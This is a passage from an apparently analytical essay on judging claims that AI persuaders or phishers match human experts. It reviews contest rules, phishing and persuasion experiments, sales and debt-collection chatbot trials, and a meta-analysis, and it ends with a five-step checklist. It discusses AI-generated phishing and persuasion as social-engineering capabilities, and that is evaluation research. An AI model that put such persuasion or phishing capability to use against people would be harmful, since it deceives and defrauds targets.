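At DEF CON, contestants may pose as IT staff, angry customers or radio hosts giving away prizes. According to McKay, they may not ask for credentials or personal data, use stories that rely on fear, or impersonate outside authorities such as the police. Typical objectives are to find out which antivirus software a company uses or how staff lock up at night. Contestants' "phishing" links lead to a harmless page of joke error messages.

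These rules are sensible, but they remove some of the methods that criminals rely on most. A good score is therefore a lower bound on what the same caller could do without the rules. The ban on credentials also changes what the contest measures, because an employee who will chat about antivirus software may still refuse to read out a password.

The AI has to obey the same bans as the experts, or it could win by using tactics they may not. But the same ban can lower one side's success rate more than the other's. Suppose that, without rules, experts would succeed with 40% of targets and an AI with 30%. If half of the experts' successes depend on fear, but only a third of the AI's do, a ban on fear brings both down to 20%. The experts would still be better without the ban, so the tie shows only that the AI matched them under those rules. Each score is a lower bound on that side's unrestricted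 skill, but the gap between the two scores could be larger or smaller than the unrestricted gap, or have the opposite sign.

The rules also have to be enforced equally for humans and AI. A referee controls the phone line at DEF CON and can presumably stop a human who breaks a rule, but an AI holding thousands of text chats may break one without anybody noticing. Researchers can search both sides' transcripts for the same violations and count those conversations as failures. Deleting them would inflate the success rate of a persuader who breaks rules mainly when a conversation is going badly. AI systems may also refuse some permitted tactics because of their developers' safeguards, which would leave those tactics available only to the humans.

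### When organisations withdraw

Organisations that allow a phishing test usually want to see the messages first. Two of the three in IBM's test withdrew after seeing them because they expected too many clicks. The organisation that stayed may have had more cautious staff, or managers who worried less about the result. If its staff were more cautious, both click rates were probably lower than they would have been across all three organisations.

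The comparison within the remaining organisation can still be fair if chance decided which employees received which email. But the result applies to a narrower group of targets, which the emails themselves helped to select. IBM does not say which email alarmed the other two organisations. If it was the human email, IBM lost the places where its experts might have had their largest lead, and if it was the AI's, IBM lost the places where the AI might have done best against them.

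Researchers can reduce this problem by agreeing on the rules with each organisation before anyone writes a message, and having an independent reviewer check the messages against those rules. Managers would then approve the kinds of deception without judging how well a particular email works. They must still be free to withdraw, so the researchers should report how many did, at what stage and why.

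### Laws on calls and recordings

A client can authorize tests of its own staff and systems, but it cannot authorize a tester to pose as a police officer, which is a crime in many countries.

US federal law generally allows a call to be recorded if one party consents, but some states, including California, require everyone's consent for confidential calls. Nevada's highest court has read that state's law as requiring everyone's consent to record phone calls. DEF CON takes place in Las Vegas, and its organisers warn the audience not to record. In the EU, a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, so researchers need a lawful basis for making and keeping it. When a call crosses a border, following the stricter law is safest.

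Without recordings, nobody can check afterwards whether a caller broke the rules or whether the referee scored an objective correctly. At the 2024 contest, two academics collected data by listening to the calls live. This is better than relying on one referee, but they couldn't replay a disputed sentence. A laboratory that gets consent to record in advance will have better evidence, but the calls will be less natural.

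US law restricts AI callers more than people who dial by hand. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which generally requires prior consent for calls using such voices to mobile phones and homes. If the human experts called strangers while the AI called only people who had agreed, the two sides would be tested on different kinds of targets. The simplest solution is to draw both sides' targets at random from one list of people who have consented.

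### Whether to recruit former scammers

A claim that AI outperforms criminals would be much more credible if the comparison group included former scammers. They are the only group that has practised the same deception on real victims, and they would know which parts of a scam are hard.

Former scammers' skill is difficult to verify. A genuine record of success is evidence of crimes, and a candidate without one can make it up. Researchers who ask for proof may later have to hand it to a court. Some former scammers committed fraud under forced labour, and being asked to do it again for a prize could distress them. Targets also face a risk after the study ends, because a week of friendly messages gives a persuader their trust and perhaps enough personal detail to find them again.

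The rules of a lawful contest would also prevent former scammers from using much of what they know, so researchers would accept the risks of hiring them and see only part of their skill. For most studies, it is probably better to employ them as advisers, who could help plan the approach and comment on anonymised transcripts while vetted professionals talk to the targets. If a study needs them as persuaders, the targets should have consented, and the platform should hide names and block any contact outside the supervised chat.

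### Hidden AI use and guesses about who is human

If a persuader secretly gets replies from an AI, the human group's results no longer reflect human skill alone. When the AI's replies are better than the persuader's own, they raise the human group's results and shrink the AI's lead. Hidden AI use is therefore unlikely to explain an AI win, but it could easily make the two groups appear tied when the AI is better.

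Hackenburg and colleagues banned pasting to prevent this, but a persuader could still have copied text by hand from a phone. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, which is slow enough to allow hand copying. However, their messages contained far fewer checkable claims than those of an AI restricted to similar length and speed, which suggests that copying was not common. Researchers who need stronger evidence could have persuaders work in a supervised room, or record their screens and keystrokes. Keystrokes can help reveal copying because people usually pause and revise more when composing a message than when copying one.

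Targets may also guess that they are talking to an AI, even if no one tells them. A reply of almost 300 words in under a second is a strong clue. The AI's measured lead will then be too small if they distrust machines and too large if they assume that machines know best.

Hackenburg and colleagues asked targets how human their partner seemed. They did not ask them to guess whether it was an AI, because most targets had several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones. The AI restricted to short, delayed messages was rated 7.5 points more human than the unrestricted AI, yet it was less persuasive. Seeming human is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's success, although the restriction also changed how much information targets received. The researchers cite a separate study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A more direct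 check would be to ask for a guess only after each target's last conversation, then compare the AI's lead between targets who guessed "AI" and those who guessed "human".

Targets may also report a change of mind just to please the researchers. The AI's effect was still present at the follow-up months later, which is some evidence against this, since a change reported out of politeness would be unlikely to last. The humans' effect had faded by then, so the follow-up provides no such evidence for their result.

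### Fatigue, waiting and people who leave

Unlike an AI, a person may tire over a day of conversations. The Oxford–AISI study ran in four-hour windows, long enough for about 17 typical conversations in a row. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders did not become less effective over successive conversations. Improvement with practice could have hidden some fatigue, but fatigue can't have had a large net effect on the comparison.

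Targets assigned to a human also waited longer. Waiting could irritate people before the chat began, or drive away the impatient ones and leave the humans with a more patient group. The researchers found that neither the longer wait nor the lower chance of finding a partner changed the AI's advantage.

Departures after matching are more serious because they may depend on the conversation. The rates differed detectably only in the first two experiments, where fewer people left the AI and control groups than the human persuader group. The human persuaders would look better than they were if the targets who left them were mostly annoyed or unconvinced, and worse if those targets had mostly changed their minds already and saw no reason to stay.

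Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds to estimate how much uneven dropout could matter. Suppose 6% of targets leave the human group and 4% leave the AI group. The method removes another 2% of those originally assigned to the AI, so that both groups keep the same share. For the result least favourable to the AI, it removes the people the AI persuaded most. If results are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 points, this lowers the AI's average by about 1 point. In the actual data, the AI remained ahead even under the least favourable assumption. The method assumes that anyone who would finish a chat with a human would also finish one with the AI. That is plausible on average, but some people may have left because of the AI's long messages.

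Experts drop out too, and only 43 of the 56 debaters returned for coaching. These 43 wrote more and made more claims afterwards. Dropout can't explain those increases, because the researchers compared each debater with their own earlier messages. But it could explain part of the estimated 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness, which compares the coached debaters with the original group. If the 13 who left had been 2 points less persuasive than the others, their absence alone would have raised the group's average by almost half a point. Comparing the 43 only with their own earlier results would remove this problem.

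### What outsiders can check without the transcripts

Hackenburg and colleagues published transcripts of only 24 of their 18,978 conversations. AISI's policy does not allow them to share the rest with third parties. The transcripts often contain personal data, and a collection that shows how much each conversation persuaded its target could help someone train a more persuasive AI. Czybik and colleagues likewise withheld the code that generated their phishing emails.

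Both of AISI's reasons are good, and outsiders can still verify much of the work. The researchers released their analysis code and enough data to reproduce every reported result, including measures calculated from the withheld transcripts. Another team can recalculate the AI's lead over each group, try a different statistical model, and compare the analysis with the preregistered plans.

That team can't check whether the measures describe the conversations accurately. An automated system counted and verified the factual claims, and outsiders can't recount them without the text. They also can't look for persuaders who pleaded for a high rating, an AI that pretended to be a person, or manipulative tactics that the original team did not measure. The 24 published examples are too few to settle these questions. Even if they were a random sample and none contained a violation, the true violation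 rate could still be almost 12% at 95% confidence.

A random sample of 300 transcripts without a violation would lower that limit to about 1%. An independent auditor could read such a sample on AISI's computers, with names and persuasion scores removed, and publish only the counts. This would probably require an exception to AISI's policy, but the transcripts would never leave its control.

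## Checking whether a parity claim survives a change of experts

A study that compares AI with one group of experts doesn't show whether another group would have done better. Researchers can partly answer this by giving several kinds of people the same task, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their experiments on policy attitudes. The table gives the results in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

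| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI's lead varied by up to 3.6 points depending on the comparison group, but it was ahead of every group. It would still be ahead if the researchers had treated any difference within 3 points as a tie, though only just against the debaters.

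The AI also outperformed the debaters by more than the debaters outperformed random laypeople. To match the AI, another group would need a larger advantage over the debaters than the debaters had over laypeople. Such a group may exist, but anyone who proposes one should explain where that advantage would come from.

One plausible source is an existing relationship. The persuaders and targets in these experiments were strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's lead may not hold over persuaders the target already knows and trusts, such as friends or doctors. This matters for social engineering because attackers often pose as a colleague or relative to exploit that kind of trust. An AI could do the same, so a fair test would have to allow both sides to do it.

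The AI's lead also depended on the targets. It was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the stance (the 25th percentile of initial agreement) and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable (the 75th). People who already agree have less room to move, which may explain part of the difference. Across the ten policy issues, the lead ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, although chance alone would probably produce a spread of almost 4 points. A reader who asks only about the experts could therefore overlook the targets, who affect the margin just as much.

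### What the check on individuals can detect

Group averages could conceal one person who matched the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues produced 318 estimates for individual persuaders, and none exceeded the AI's. But they pulled each estimate towards the group's average, which made it almost impossible for any to be higher. The result is therefore weak evidence that no individual could beat the AI.

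The adjustment works roughly as follows:

adjusted score = group average + R × (own score − group average),

where R is the reliability of the person's score. Take a debater with 18 conversations, and suppose that results vary by 20 points from one conversation to the next. With the estimated between-persuader spread of 0.7 points,

R = 0.49 / (0.49 + 400/18) ≈ 0.02.

If this debater scored 20 points above the debaters' average, the adjusted score would be only about 0.4 points above it. For the adjusted score to reach the AI's 13.9 points, the unadjusted score would have to be about 260 points above average, on a scale that runs from 0 to 100. Even with a spread of 2 points, it would have to be about 37 points above average. The highest adjusted estimate, 9.9 points, belonged to a coached debater and was barely above the coached group's average of 9.7.

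The adjustment is still sensible, because the best guess about someone with 18 noisy results is that they resemble their colleagues. But the finding that nobody exceeded the AI mostly follows from the finding that the spread was small. So does the estimate that a new persuader from any of the groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI. That estimate also assumes that skill is normally distributed, which may not be true of a profession with a few extraordinary members.

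Without the adjustment, an exceptional person could appear in the results but would probably go unnoticed. Someone truly 3 points more persuasive than the AI would have about a one in six chance of scoring significantly above it after 18 conversations. Together, the two checks are good evidence that people at the AI's level are rare in these groups, but weak evidence that there are none. A claim about the most persuasive human alive would therefore need much longer trials of the leading candidates.

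### Giving to Save the Children

In the donation experiment, both the task and the outcome suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity. Compared with the control, the AI increased the share of the £1 bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points (95% interval 16.6 to 26.0), and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 (1.5 to 11.6). The AI therefore raised about 15p more per person than the canvassers did.

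Dividing 21.3 by 6.6 gives 3.2, which is why the paper's abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective. The ratio is much less certain than it sounds, because the canvassers' effect is small and imprecise. Suppose that the AI's lead over them was exactly 14.7 points. If the canvassers' true effect was 1.5 points, the ratio would be

(1.5 + 14.7) / 1.5 ≈ 10.8,

and if it was 11.6, the ratio would be

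(11.6 + 14.7) / 11.6 ≈ 2.3.

Fieller's method also allows for uncertainty in the lead. It keeps every ratio r for which (A − C) − r(H − C) lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. From the published intervals, it gives a range of about 2.1 to 11.5.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the control group, which had only 341 people, while 1,528 talked to the AI and 1,019 talked to a canvasser. The control group doesn't affect the difference between the AI and the canvassers, so the lead of 14.7 points has a much tighter interval, from 11.3 to 18.1. This makes "about 15p more per person" a better summary than "three times as much".

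The size of the AI's lead also depends on the outcome measured. The AI increased the share of people who gave anything by 6.0 points more than the canvassers did (2.6 to 9.5), and donors gave 12.9 points more of the bonus on average (10.0 to 15.8). A study that counted only donors, as phishing studies count clicks, would still have found the AI ahead but would have missed the larger gifts.

This experiment is strong evidence that switching from policy to fundraising did not let the human experts outperform the AI. It is weaker evidence about fundraisers at their best, since the interval is consistent with typing having reduced the canvassers' effect almost to nothing. The targets were also giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received, and people may guard their savings more carefully.

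### The same comparison months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered, of 2,782 people from the policy experiments. The AI's effect had fallen to 1.9 points and the humans' to 0.4, so the AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4).

Waiting therefore reduced the lead by more than any change of experts did. With a parity margin of 3 points, the AI was clearly ahead immediately after the conversation, but months later its lead was small enough to count as parity. The immediate result matters more for a scam, where the victim may pay within the hour, and the later result matters more for a referendum six months away, unless the campaign can talk to the same voters again.

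The donation result faded too. About four and a half months after the experiment, targets received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to the charity. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI's estimated lead was 1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 5.0. The 90% interval is about −1.6 to 4.4, which shows parity within a margin of 5 points but not 4.

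### When the choice of workers decides the result

In the policy experiments, the choice of humans changed only the size of the AI's lead, but in an earlier field trial it determined whether the AI had a lead at all. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The calls offered a loan renewal on attractive terms. When customers were not told they were talking to a chatbot, the chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones.

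The trial would have shown a large victory for AI if the company had lent the researchers only its newest staff, and a tie if it had lent them only proficient staff. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, headlined its notice "Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times Compared to Some Human Employees". Repeating that headline without the word "some" would make a much stronger claim.

Disclosure mattered just as much. Purchases fell by almost 80% when the chatbot identified itself before the conversation. On a scale where proficient workers' sales are 100, the undisclosed chatbot's were also about 100, the inexperienced workers' about 25 and the disclosed chatbot's about 20. The last two figures are too rough to rank, so a company that had to disclose its chatbots could not have counted on them to match even its inexperienced workers.

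The tie with proficient workers is also less precise than "as effective as" suggests. The trial had six conditions, so if they were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 customers. With a purchase rate of 20%, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions would extend about 3.5 percentage points in either direction. That could establish parity for a company willing to lose five sales per hundred calls, but not for one willing to lose only two.

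These chatbots are at least seven years old and made highly structured calls, so the trial can't show how a current system would compare. The penalty for disclosure may also have changed, because it was smaller among customers who had already used AI, and far more people have used AI now than in 2019.

### AI debt collectors

Persuading someone to accept an attractive loan is easier than persuading them to pay money they would rather keep. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the harder task, debt collection, in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*. They used debts at a large online lender in China that became overdue between April 2021 and late 2022, and human collectors did substantially better than AI callers.

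The company's rules created two comparisons. Debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less left to repay generally stayed with AI callers permanently, while larger ones went to humans by the sixth day. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below the threshold with debts just above it, since their borrowers should otherwise be very similar. They measured the value of repayments, discounted for delay, as a share of the amount overdue. After a month, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less than the humans, and after a year it was still about 5 points behind.

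The second comparison was a randomised experiment with larger debts. The company assigned half of a test sample to human callers throughout, and the other half to AI callers until the fifth day and humans afterwards. By day five, the AI had collected 12 points less than the humans. The gap shrank to 2 points by day ten but was still 0.7 points after a year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

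Less experienced collectors would not have changed the verdict. The company assigned debts to its callers at random, so Choi and colleagues could compare staff who had joined within the previous four months with more senior ones. On the first day of calls, the junior staff collected 1.1 points less than the senior staff, while the AI collected 8.8 points less than human callers as a whole. Even the junior callers must therefore have been almost 8 points ahead of the AI. Experience made a very large difference in the sales trial but a very small one here, so readers cannot assume that the experts' skill level will matter equally in every trade.

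The human collectors had some advantages unrelated to skill. They made 29% more calls per borrower on the first day, and at some stages they called borrowers' relatives and colleagues more often. But differences in the time between calls explained only about 1.7 points of the 8.8-point gap. From April 2022, the company stopped both humans and AI from calling relatives and colleagues before the fifth day. The AI still collected 9.4 points less over the first days, compared with 13.3 under the old policy.

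The company also based part of the collectors' pay on how much they collected, an incentive that is hard to reproduce in a paid study. That incentive makes the result good evidence about whether those AI callers could replace working professionals, at least when judged by the money collected.

The result was much closer once Choi and colleagues subtracted the callers' wages. On small debts, the AI's remaining deficit was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. On larger debts, weighted by their value, the humans still had a small but significant lead after a year. The calculation leaves out the cost of recruiting and managing more than 2,000 callers and of developing the software.

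### Why the two trials disagree

The obvious explanation for the different verdicts is that the tasks differed. A borrower gives something up by repaying, whereas a customer may welcome a loan on good terms. Choi and colleagues found that borrowers were 21 points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human. Those who promised an AI were also less likely to pay by the end of the day, perhaps because people feel less obliged to keep their word to a machine.

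But the callers differed as well as the tasks. The lender's AI had a synthetic voice that borrowers could easily recognise, while the chatbots that matched proficient salespeople did not disclose that they were AI. A chatbot that did disclose this sold far less. In both trials, people may therefore have resisted machines they recognised, in which case the task might explain little of the difference. A better test would use the same AI voice for both tasks, with and without disclosure.

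The lender's AI was also primitive by current standards. It sorted each reply from a borrower into one of seven categories and answered from a script. The company upgraded it five times during the study, but the best upgrade raised collections over the first five days by only about 3 points, which left it far behind the human callers. A current voice system can answer unexpected questions and may not sound like a machine, so it might do much better. The trial is strong evidence that humans outperformed the AI callers of 2021 and 2022, but it doesn't show that they are still ahead in 2026.

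### What an average can hide

An average of these two trials would describe neither one well, though it might suggest that AI and humans are about equally persuasive on the phone. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its average difference of 0.02 standard deviations comes from 12 comparisons in seven studies, with 17,422 participants. It is precise enough to show parity with a margin of 0.1, but readers usually want to know about a particular system and a particular kind of expert.

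About 76% of the variation between the published results reflects real differences between studies. Combined with the sampling error expected from the studies' sample sizes, this implies that the true differences have a standard deviation of roughly 0.10 around the average. The true result for a new study of the same general kind would probably lie between −0.2 and +0.25. If the outcome were a click rate of around 20%, that range would run from 8 fewer clicks per hundred messages for the AI to 10 more.

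The meta-analysis can't show how much of this variation comes from the choice of humans, because it didn't code studies by the expertise of the human persuaders. It coded them by AI model, subject, format, message length, outcome and several other features. Its participant category separates the general population from educated people, which doesn't distinguish a crowdworker from a professional campaigner. To compare AI with experts, a reader would have to go back to the seven studies and classify the human persuaders by expertise.

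The AI models varied too, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers tried to separate the effects of AI model, format and subject in a single statistical model, which appeared to explain 82% of the variation between studies. But it estimated five effects and an intercept from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may fit chance patterns. Some of its estimates are hard to believe. GPT-3 models come out as more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other features are held constant. The estimates also imply that Claude should have done slightly worse than humans in the quiz experiment with paid crowdworkers, but it did 7.6 points better.

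The meta-analysis is of little help for social engineering because none of its seven studies tested phishing or vishing. They covered subjects such as politics, health and propaganda. The literature search ended in May 2025, so it also missed the Oxford–AISI experiments. Adding those would probably raise the average, but the result would still be weak evidence about penetration testers.

### How to judge a claim

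A tie is the easiest result to change, because anything that favours one side can turn it into a win for that side. Readers can use five steps to test a claim that the AI matched or beat the experts.

1. Write down exactly what the claim is. "Matches professionals", "could replace professionals" and "exceeds the best humans" need different evidence. If the claim is parity, look for a margin that the researchers set in advance and check that the 90% interval lies inside it. If they set none, choose one that would matter for your own decision.
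2. Find out who the humans were, how many took part, and how many messages or conversations each contributed. If a paper describes them only as "experts", treat their expertise as unknown.
3. Check what evidence there was of their skill, what they gained by succeeding, and how much time and information they had. Note which side each difference favours. Low pay makes an AI look better than it should, while secret use of AI by the human persuaders makes it look worse.
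4. Name a group that could plausibly reverse the verdict, and work out how much better or worse than the original group it would have to be. Compare that figure with differences that researchers have actually measured between groups.
5. Restate the claim with the people, task, medium, AI system and date that the evidence covers, and remove anything broader.

The fourth step is open to abuse, because a sceptic can always imagine a more persuasive human. It is fair to dismiss a proposed group if nobody could find or hire its members, or if there is no evidence that they are more skilled. But they don't have to be exceptional. If the sales trial had tested only novices, a reader could have proposed the same company's proficient staff as the stronger group.

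### Applying the steps to a phishing tie

The 2024 study *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* reported that AI emails performed on par with emails by human experts, but its groups of about 25 people were far too small to support this parity claim. With click rates near 54%, showing that the two rates are within 5 points of each other would require about 1,700 recipients per group, even if all writers were equally good.

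The human comparison was a single email to the whole group, apparently written by the researchers, and the study reported no test of how well they write such emails. Only the AI used information about each recipient, so the comparison favours the AI.

Professional phishing testers might reverse the result if they wrote to each person using the same profiles that the AI had. They would only need to do slightly better than the original writers to turn the tie into a human lead, and measured differences between human emails are much larger than that. The human click rate was 25 points higher in the previous year's experiment, although the recipients were different.

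The result could also shift in the AI's favour, because the models tested date from 2024 and current ones might write more convincing emails from the same profiles. A new test comparing professional testers with a current AI could therefore favour either side, and the earlier tie is weak evidence about which.

The evidence supports a much narrower claim than parity with human experts. In 2024, an automated system that personalised its emails got about the same click rate as one general email written by people who knew the subject well. The recipients were university volunteers, too few to rule out a large difference. To claim that AI matches professional phishing testers, researchers would need perhaps 20 testers, each writing several individual emails. They would also need more than 1,700 recipients on each side, because differences between writers add to the uncertainty.
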